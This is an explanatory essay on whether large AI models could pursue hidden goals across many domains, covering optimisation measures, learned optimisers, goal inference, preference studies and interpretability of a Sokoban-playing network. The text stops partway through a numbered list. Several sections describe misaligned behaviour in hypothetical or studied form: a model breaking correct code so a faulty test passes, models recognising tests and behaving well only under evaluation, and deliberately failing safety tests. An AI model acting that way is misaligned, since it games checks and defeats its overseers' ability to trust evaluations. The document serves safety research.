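# Opaque cross-domain optimisation in large models: what it means, how it could be detected, and why it resists inspection

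## What "optimisation", "cross-domain" and "opaque" mean

An AI model performs opaque cross-domain optimisation when it steers outcomes in many unrelated fields and people cannot read its internal workings. The phrase describes a possibility and is not an established technical term. "Cross-domain optimisation" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, who in 2008 equated intelligence with "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Opaque" comes from separate research on machine-learning systems whose decisions even their builders cannot explain.

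Optimisation, cross-domain and opaque describe separate properties, and a system can have some without the others. A chess engine optimises, but only at chess. An image classifier can be opaque without pursuing any goal. A large company seeks profit in a dozen fields, but it publishes an annual report that anyone can read. A system with all three properties is harder to oversee than any of these. Suppose that one model writes software, screens job applicants and drafts contracts, and that in each field it slightly favours options that would make people depend on it more. A reviewer who looks at one field sees competent work with a small bias. To see the common aim, someone would have to compare the model's work in all three fields or find the aim inside the model.

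### How a language model computes and learns

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 runs.

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in a way that helps people study a model's internal workings. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, runs through the whole network at each position in the text. It holds a few hundred numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer in turn reads from the stream, computes something and adds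 the result back. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. One part of a layer, the attention heads, carries information from one position in the text to another, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. The other part, a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into scores for the next token.

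The weights are the numbers that fix how each layer reads, computes and writes, and they stay the same for every input. The activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. Anyone with a copy of the model can look up every weight and record every activation.

A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text. After each batch, an algorithm called gradient descent changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Developers then train the model further for the work they want it to do, often with reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, a scoring process rates them, and the algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The rating may come from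 people, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In both stages, the score that training pushes the model to improve is called the training objective, which defines success without specifying how the network should achieve it.

Many recent models also reason in writing before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, attributes significant gains, especially in mathematics, coding and science, to systems that use more computing power on intermediate steps before a final answer. The text of those steps is called the chain of thought. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so the model can use the text as working memory. But each pass runs through all the model's layers and adds only one token to the text.

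### Yudkowsky's measure

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on steering. It needs a preference ordering, meaning a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, and a way to count the outcomes that could have happened. One takes the outcome that did happen, counts how many outcomes rank at least as high, and divides by the total. The result is the share of the space that would have been at least as good. Optimisation power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

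$$\text{power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

For example, a panel of ten on-off switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. If a person wants exactly one of them and the panel ends up in that setting, the share is 1/1,024 and the power is 10 bits. If the person would have been equally happy with any of four settings, the share is 4/1,024 and the power is 8 bits. Each further bit halves the target. The logarithm keeps the figures manageable, because real achievements are far rarer than one in a thousand. Yudkowsky's example is the number of times a book's letters would have to be randomly shuffled to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

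Simple counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, therefore restates the measure using a default distribution, an estimate of how likely each outcome would be if nobody intervened. Two bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance of happening by default. With eight equally likely outcomes, the second best scores two bits.

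On this measure, an outcome that ranks very high and would almost never happen by default is a reason to suspect that something aimed at it. But a ranking can be invented to fit any outcome. Thirty coin flips always produce a sequence that was improbable in advance, and we can imagine a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer is to attribute a goal to a system only if stating the goal, and how strongly the system pursues it, shortens the description of what the system does. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as "it wants to land heads".

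The dependence on a ranking and a count is also the measure's main weakness, and readers soon found cases it handles badly. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then encloses a star in solar collectors to power its search for proof that the coin is gone. It scores about one bit, because half of the default outcomes would have satisfied it. Another commenter pointed out that a fool with the password to a vast, abandoned bank account would outscore Einstein. A third compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million identical binary digits. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. The second is to output ten million binary digits that make a pleasant song when played as an audio file. Many more strings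 qualify, so the score is lower, even though the task is harder.

Yudkowsky replied that the digit task looks easy only to someone who has already spotted the short program, and that a solver limited to blind guessing would find it harder than the song. That seems right, but it means that the bits measure how rare a result is, not the cleverness or effort behind it. The default distribution is another problem, because a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that working out such defaults is the entire problem, since it amounts to knowing beforehand which goals are difficult.

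Yudkowsky offered the measure as an ideal to approximate and never expected exact values for most real problems. When a language model drafts a contract, for example, nobody can list the possible consequences or say how often each would follow from a random draft. Qualitatively, optimising means steering towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering and would be rare by chance, and this idea does not require such a list.

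### Efficiency and the many domains

Optimisation power alone is a poor definition of intelligence, because a slow and wasteful process can accumulate a lot of it. Natural selection built the eye and the wing, but it took billions of years and a vast number of trials. Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this division makes little sense, and that one should instead ask how output on a given task changes as each input changes. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded much of the objection. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second is probably much better designed. He called the division "handwaving" and accepted that there might be only a partial ordering of intelligences, in which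 some pairs cannot be ranked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, nevertheless adopted the formula in *What is Intelligence?* (2013) as a working definition that is "still imprecise".

A domain is a field of tasks with its own rules and skills, such as chess, programming or negotiation. "Cross-domain" excludes machines like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue steered chess positions extremely well but could steer nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work, whereas a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. If the rules had allowed it, Kasparov could have won by knocking the computer off the table. That would have taken few bits of optimisation, but Deep Blue could not have countered it because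 it did not represent the physical events involved. Similarly, a safeguard that covers only one domain cannot counter what a system does in others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no principled number of domains a system must cover to count as general. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort them into types or weight the types against each other. It is always possible to build a scoring model that gives a precise number for a system's general intelligence, but an equally plausible model can give a very different number. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some things and poor at others, in combinations unlike any human profile. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online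 news article on that year's international expert review, gives an example from early 2026, when general-purpose models could excel in complex contexts and still fail to count objects.

The argument rules out a single scale, but systems can still be compared. If one system does better than another in every domain, it is the more capable of the two under any sensible weighting. This is the partial ordering that Yudkowsky had been prepared to accept. Claims about cross-domain steering should therefore name the domains, because "the model favours the same outcome in hiring, coding and negotiation" is much easier to check than "the model is a general optimiser".

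"Cross-domain optimisation" can also mean either that a model is *able* to optimise in many domains or that it pursues *one outcome* across them. Current assistants can already write programs, plan trips and argue cases, each time towards whatever end the user has set. Yudkowsky's measure takes a preference ordering as given, so it can't be used to decide whether a single ordering lies behind all this work. Broad skill is necessary for the second, more worrying kind of optimisation, but is only weak evidence of it.

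### Optimised, or optimising

Yudkowsky's measure concerns results, and very different mechanisms can produce the same result. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. Their example is a bottle cap, which holds water in the bottle very reliably. Few randomly shaped bits of plastic would do that. The cap works because a designer searched for a suitable shape, although the cap itself does no searching.

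Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible weights. A trained network may or may not meet it. Most image classifiers are presumably like the bottle cap, in that training shaped them to make few errors but they don't search when they classify. But a network could also learn to run its own search, because predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best is a good way to score well on many tasks. Such a network is a learned optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the whole network in so far as it runs such an algorithm, not to a separate agent inside it.

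A learned optimiser has an internal objective as well as the training objective chosen by its developers. The internal objective is the goal represented inside the model that its computation uses to choose between options. Nobody writes this goal down; it is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The training objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An internal objective that gives 1 for reaching something red would earn the same score in every training maze. The two objectives differ in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. If the agent has learned the red-object goal, it will use the navigation skills it gained in training to reach the red objects. The training objective cannot correct this behaviour, because once training has ended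 only the weights determine what the network does.

They draw a parallel with evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced people who use contraception, but stress that this is only an analogy. The maze illustrates the argument better. It also shows the general rule that behaviour does not determine a unique objective. As long as all the doors are red, the agent acts the same way under either goal, so an observer cannot tell from its actions which goal it has.

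The 2019 definition is strict, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether explicit search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goal-directed behaviour. They also admit that nobody has a formal specification of optimisation that software could check a network against. A model might have no search and no stored goal, only thousands of learned habits that all happen to push towards the same outcome. It could exert many bits of optimisation by Yudkowsky's measure, but it would not be an optimiser under the 2019 definition, and an inspector who looked only for a search procedure would clear it. A study may therefore find evidence that a model steers outcomes without finding evidence of an internal objective, or the reverse.

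### Three sources of opacity

Whether a model has an internal objective depends on its internals, so it matters why those are hard to read. In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. First, companies and states deliberately keep algorithms secret. Second, most people lack the technical training to read an algorithm even when they have access to it. Third, some opacity arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate.

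Each form of opacity calls for a different response. Disclosure or a confidential audit addresses secrecy, and training or hired experts address lack of expertise. None of these resolves the opacity of the computation itself. A developer's own specialists may have access to every weight and activation and still be unable to explain what the numbers mean. All three forms affect large language models, and public debate often confuses them, for example by treating a company's release of its weights as transparency. Releasing the weights ends one kind of secrecy but gives outsiders the same unreadable numbers that the developer has.

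The transformer's design partly explains why its computation is hard to read. The individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues show that one could rotate the stream's space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically even though every number in the stream has changed. Any meaning belongs to patterns across many numbers. The stream also has limited room. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons (the single computing units of the multilayer perceptrons) as the stream has numbers. These neurons all have to communicate through the stream with a similar number of neurons in the later layers, so their messages must overlap. Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

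Opaque computation can still be readable in principle. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding it to reconstructing source code from a compiled program, which is laborious but possible. They had some success with toy transformers that had one or two layers and no multilayer perceptrons. In these they identified "induction heads", attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, which lets a model complete an unusual name that appeared earlier in the text. By 2021 they had made much less progress on models with multilayer perceptrons, which include all full-sized models. Whether a mechanism counts as opaque depends on the tools available at the time, so one that nobody can read now may have a plain description a few years later.

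## Inferring a model's goals from its behaviour

An observer who cannot read a model's internals can still watch what the model does and ask which goal would best predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic defence of this approach, arguing that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. The approach suits opaque models because observers can use it without access to weights or activations.

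### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The calculation starts from a candidate goal, written as a utility function that gives every outcome a score. It then needs a forecast of how something with that goal would act. A forecast of perfect play would be too strict, because a clumsy agent can have goals too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a family of forecasts, one for each level of competence. Each forecast is as random as it can be while still reaching a given average score, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) MEG is the margin by which the best of these forecasts beats a blind guess:

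$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{\text{decisions}} \left(\log \pi_\beta(\text{action}) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, π_β is the forecast for goal U at competence β, and n is the number of actions available at each decision. The first logarithm is high when the forecast gave a high probability to what the system did, and the second is the score of the blind guess.

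In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The forecast weights each direction by e raised to the power of β times its utility. At β = log 2 the weights are 2 and ½, so the forecast probability of moving towards the cheese is 2/(2 + ½), or 80%, which matches the mouse's behaviour. The average log-probability of this forecast is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a blind guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that never missed would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. In base-2 logarithms the perfect mouse would score one bit, the same as Yudkowsky's measure gives for hitting one of two equally likely outcomes.

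As with Yudkowsky's bits, success at an easy goal counts for little. In a small simulated grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target region and worked out the best behaviour for each size. The score for the true goal fell as the region grew, because more ways of acting would have reached it. But the score stayed high when they let an algorithm search for the best-fitting goal. The agent was heading for the nearest target squares, so its behaviour also fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those.

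The score also depends heavily on what the observer chooses to measure. Any system that acts without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. A system can also score low because nobody thought to measure what it is steering. If a model nudges its users to depend on it, researchers can detect this with MEG only if they already suspect it and can measure dependence. Calculating the score also requires an environment where researchers can try out alternative behaviour, so a log of past conversations is not enough.

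*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition of MEG and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this, treating a MEG score as the evidence of goals that a chosen set of variables provides. They warn that finding no such evidence does not show that a model has no goals.

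### Why behaviour does not fix the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward function, the score the agent is maximising, from its behaviour. The main difficulty, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested, as a heuristic, choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives.

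Watching an agent in many different environments removes much of the ambiguity if the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why this assumption matters. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A chess player who loses every game might want to win and plan badly, or want to lose and plan well. The player might also want nothing and move by fixed habit, or want, in each position, exactly the move he or she makes.

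Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would output a description of it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The "fixed habit" and "exactly that move" explanations add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the minimum length. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. The simplest explanations therefore include absurd ones, and every sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length. The argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

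This limits Yudkowsky's rule that we should attribute a goal only where it shortens the description. A short description may justify the claim that a system is steering towards a goal without showing which goal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. It is much less clear which assumptions suit a language model. Even though MEG assumes that errors are random, it gives the same score, 0.69, to a mouse that always flees the cheese and one that always finds it.

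As the maze with red doors showed, even a competent agent's goal is uncertain if the observer has seen it in only some situations. The same is true of a language model. Suppose a company trains a model to repair programs and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes its tests. The model's goal might be to make programs meet their specifications, or to make them pass their tests. In training, every test is correct and thorough, so the same repairs serve both goals. After release, the model encounters a faulty test that passes only if names are sorted from Z to A, although the specification requires A to Z. A model with the first goal would keep the correct code and report the test, while a model with the second would break the code so that the test passes.

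That case separates the two goals but doesn't rule out others. Reporting the faulty test fits the goal of meeting the specification, but it also fits the goal of passing tests by any means unless a person is likely to check. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) adds that vastly more functions fit a finite set of training cases than are correct in every case. Its example is an image classifier that has learned to associate insects with the foliage behind them, and so may miss an insect on an unusual background.

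### A model in a grid world

If a model's behaviour is consistent with several goals, internal evidence might narrow them down. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural and internal evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. About 97% of its moves were optimal on 7×7 grids, and about 79% on 15×15 grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the structure of the task rather than to familiar layouts.

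When Arghal and colleagues put a locked door in the model's way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. They conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

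The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a particular property from a model's activations. One probe reconstructed the grid, labelling about 70% of the squares correctly and placing the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. The researchers then checked which moves would have been best if this decoded map had been the real one. On average, 58% of the model's mistakes were good moves on the decoded map. Some of that agreement must be luck, since two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid, and the true grid still predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded one. But the result supports a distinction that can't be drawn from behaviour alone, between an agent that isn't trying to reach the goal and one that is mistaken about where the goal is.

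Another probe, meant to detect plans, predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time before the model began its written reasoning and 66% of the time afterwards. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, possibly because the model discarded the map once it had chosen a move.

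The causal evidence is weaker. The researchers copied in activations from a run with the goal or the agent in a different place, to see whether the model would change its moves accordingly. The moves changed accordingly only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The maps and plans are therefore readable, but nobody has shown that the model uses them to choose its moves. The prompt also stated the goal, so the researchers knew what to look for, which an inspector usually doesn't.

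### Does a large model have one objective?

A goal given in a prompt lasts for one task. Researchers disagree about whether large models also have their own objective that stays the same across domains.

The best evidence that they do comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average value μ and a spread σ, so that the probability of preferring outcome A to outcome B is

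$$\text{probability} = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_A - \mu_B, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

Here d is the gap between the two averages and s is the combined spread. Φ converts d/s into a probability, which is 50% when there is no gap and about 84% when the gap equals the combined spread. The fit improved steadily with model size, whereas no set of utilities would fit unrelated answers well. The largest models' choices formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with a quarter for random choices. Larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average of its possible results. When they answered open questions, they named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

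Some of these preferences would be hard to notice in any single answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose as if one life in Japan were worth roughly ten in the United States, though it might deny this preference if asked outright. One would expect this kind of pattern from a hidden ordering that covers many fields.

But the preferences may not drive what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and found the same coherence, with fitted utilities predicting 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that if a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low in that model's preferences. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome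 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could have done better work, since their work won 76.8% of comparisons when they were urged to try hard. Work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. One reservation is that three of the four sets of outcomes consisted of lives saved, so even a low-ranked outcome was usually good. Still, a model that optimised for its measured preferences across domains should have shown some effect in 8,400 comparisons.

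The preferences also shift with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put similar choices to five models, either as bare questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life in another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the question had much less effect. In a companion test of how models rank countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest model was the least. This runs against the idea that preferences become more stable as models improve, though five models are too few to establish a trend. A model drafting a Reddit post may also be predicting what a Reddit user would choose, in which case its choice would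 be little evidence of any preference of its own.

Studies of other kinds of choice have had similar results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds highly consistent rankings when models must answer with a single token, but leaves open whether the same preferences govern long chains of reasoning. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in the preferences models reveal through their choices.

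Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, offers an explanation for such results. According to the theory, training by reward builds up many separate dispositions, or shards, that are activated by particular situations, and an agent's apparent goals come from whichever shards are active. If so, there is no reason to expect a model to use the same exchange rate between lives in a news article and in a video script. The theory also fits the useless key, because the sight of a key seems to trigger an old habit unrelated to the task. However, it can fit almost any pattern of behaviour unless someone specifies in advance which shards a model has and what activates them. A single objective that depends on context could produce the same shifts.

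Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through failures. If a model pursues the wrong goal, its errors should be consistent. If it is a "hot mess", they should be scattered. The researchers put each question to a model at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

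Error-incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer on every try, to 1, for a model whose errors are pure scatter. The tests covered science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from mid-2025 or earlier. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the higher their error-incoherence. Even on the same question, longer attempts were more scattered than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became, if anything, more scattered.

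Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser step by step. As the transformers got larger, they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. The case for a hot mess rests on this difference, because keeping to a goal over many steps is a separate skill and errors accumulate unless something corrects them. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

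Critics on the forum LessWrong criticised the definition. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that the ratio ignores how often a model fails, so a superhuman system with tiny errors, nearly all of them variance, would count as highly incoherent, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of the main result. For many questions, a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one, so the scatter may come from the questions rather than the models.

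Measuring bias and variance can also miss cross-domain optimisation. Both are defined only relative to a correct answer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so their study could not measure hidden objectives. A model that always gives acceptable answers, but prefers those that make people depend on it, makes no errors to split into bias and variance.

The evidence so far suggests that models rank options consistently within a fixed format, but that these rankings only weakly influence their other behaviour. Different training could change that. An Anthropic researcher argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that current models mostly express personas, characters already present in the pretrained model, because developers have done little training on long real-world tasks. Running a business for profit over months rewards acquiring resources and influence, and the researcher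 argues that enough training on such tasks would select for coherent agents with long-term goals.

### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves under observation as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, undermines this assumption. It also makes two goals that agree on every training case much harder to distinguish. "Behave well" and "behave well when tested" lead to different behaviour only in situations that the model does not take for tests, and evaluators struggle to create such situations.

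A clean test record is weaker evidence of good behaviour if a badly behaved model could recognise most of the tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise. If it has a 50% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing twenty in a row is less than one in a million. If it has a 95% chance, that rises to about 36%. A model that always behaves well would pass all twenty, so the same clean record is overwhelming evidence for the well-behaved model in the first case but favours it by less than three to one in the second. In practice the tests are not independent. Tests written by one team tend to share features that reveal them as tests, and a model that has learned to spot one of these features will recognise the whole set, however many tests the team adds.

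Recognising a test does not prove that a model has bad intent, since it may act as it would have anyway. Recognition can also lead a model to behave worse than it otherwise would. A model that takes a contrived scenario for fiction may play the villain, and Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals might fail a safety test on purpose if failing served those goals.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports signs that models are getting better at telling when they are being evaluated, and recommends testing them on records of real work, such as AI researchers' own use of models. These records are harder to distinguish from deployment, but they come from the past, and a capable model may eventually notice that. A model may also recognise a test without writing so in its chain of thought, and researchers have begun to look for signs of this in activations. Looking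 there may give the evaluator an advantage. The paper argues that a more capable model can get better at acting well under test, but it is not clear that it can get better at not thinking about the test while taking it.

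## Search and planning found inside neural networks

A learned optimiser would have to contain several options, a way of evaluating them and a goal that directs the evaluation. In a hand-written chess engine, a programmer can point to the code that lists the legal moves and the replies to them, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best score. In a trained network, researchers have to look for the equivalents, if there are any, among millions of numbers.

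Researchers also have to distinguish having a plan from searching for one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network represents a plan causally if a simple probe can read the future actions from its activations and changing those activations changes the actions to match. To search, the network must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. A commuter who walks to the station by habit has a plan in this sense but hasn't searched for it.

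### A goal that could be swapped

A route-finding program takes its destination as an input. Anyone who knows where the program stores the destination can read it, and can redirect the program by changing that one entry. If a large model had learned a similar design, an inspector who found the entry could read the model's goal without comparing its work in every domain.

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, built on this idea with a proposal called "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the model's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then find the internal search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. Because they would set the internal objective directly, it could no longer differ from the intended one by accident. They would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth did not consider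 the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

The proposal assumes that a model's concepts correspond closely enough to human ones for people to recognise them. It also assumes that the model solves problems with a general search process that would work for many goals. The most detailed evidence on whether training produces such a process comes from small networks that play games.

### How a network plans in Sokoban

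Sokoban is a common test of planning because one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target square, and a box pushed into a corner can't be pulled back out.

The best-understood network that plays Sokoban follows a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has only about 1.29 million weights. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations with one number for every square of the board. The network computes a square's new value from the old values on that square and its neighbours, using small tables of weights called kernels. It runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move, which makes it a recurrent network. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards of 10 points for solving a level and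 1 point for each box pushed onto a target, and a penalty of 0.1 for every step. It had no built-in search procedure or simulator of the game.

Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels if it had extra time before its first move. That suggested planning, although complicated habits might have had the same effect. To find out, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the activations at each square. One probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction, and another did the same for the player's movements. Both did far better than probes trained only on the board, so the activations contained information that the network had computed. Before the first push, the probes' predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to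 targets. Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained their own copy of the network, could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead.

A readable plan might still be a by-product that plays no part in choosing moves. The probes offer a way to check. For each possible answer k, such as "a box will leave this square to the right", a probe has a list of weights, w. It multiplies these with the activations g at the square to get a score, and the researchers changed the activations by adding the same weights to them:

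$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g, \qquad g' = g + w_k$$

The new activations always score higher for answer k, so the edit should make the network act as if k were part of its plan. Bush and colleagues built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 for the player and 200 for a box. Without edits, the network chose the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, and the box did so in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of the same size worked in at most about a third of levels. In the examples they examined, the decoded plan also changed to the long route.

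### What the network does with extra time

Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it fifteen extra passes through its layers. Over those passes, the decoded plans increasingly matched its later behaviour. In tests by Taufeeque and colleagues, six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In most of the levels that the network could solve only with the extra time, it would otherwise have pushed the first box onto a target an average of about four steps too early and blocked the rest.

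At the start of some levels, the network also walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its score. Its plans improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers made it wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still at a lower penalty, and these replaced many of the circles with waiting. The network therefore seems to have learned to circle to gain time for planning, though a small share of the circles may be accidental.

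### How the plan comes about

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the network's algorithm from its weights. They found that probes were unnecessary because individual channels held the plan. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will move right. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold future movements of boxes or the player. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can represent two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times.

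To test the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let those channels start again from the current board. Doing this to all the path channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference was not due to the larger number of path channels. Directly editing the box-movement channels made the network take a chosen alternative move in 86.3% of cases.

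The plan grows as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the player write the first few arrows next to them.
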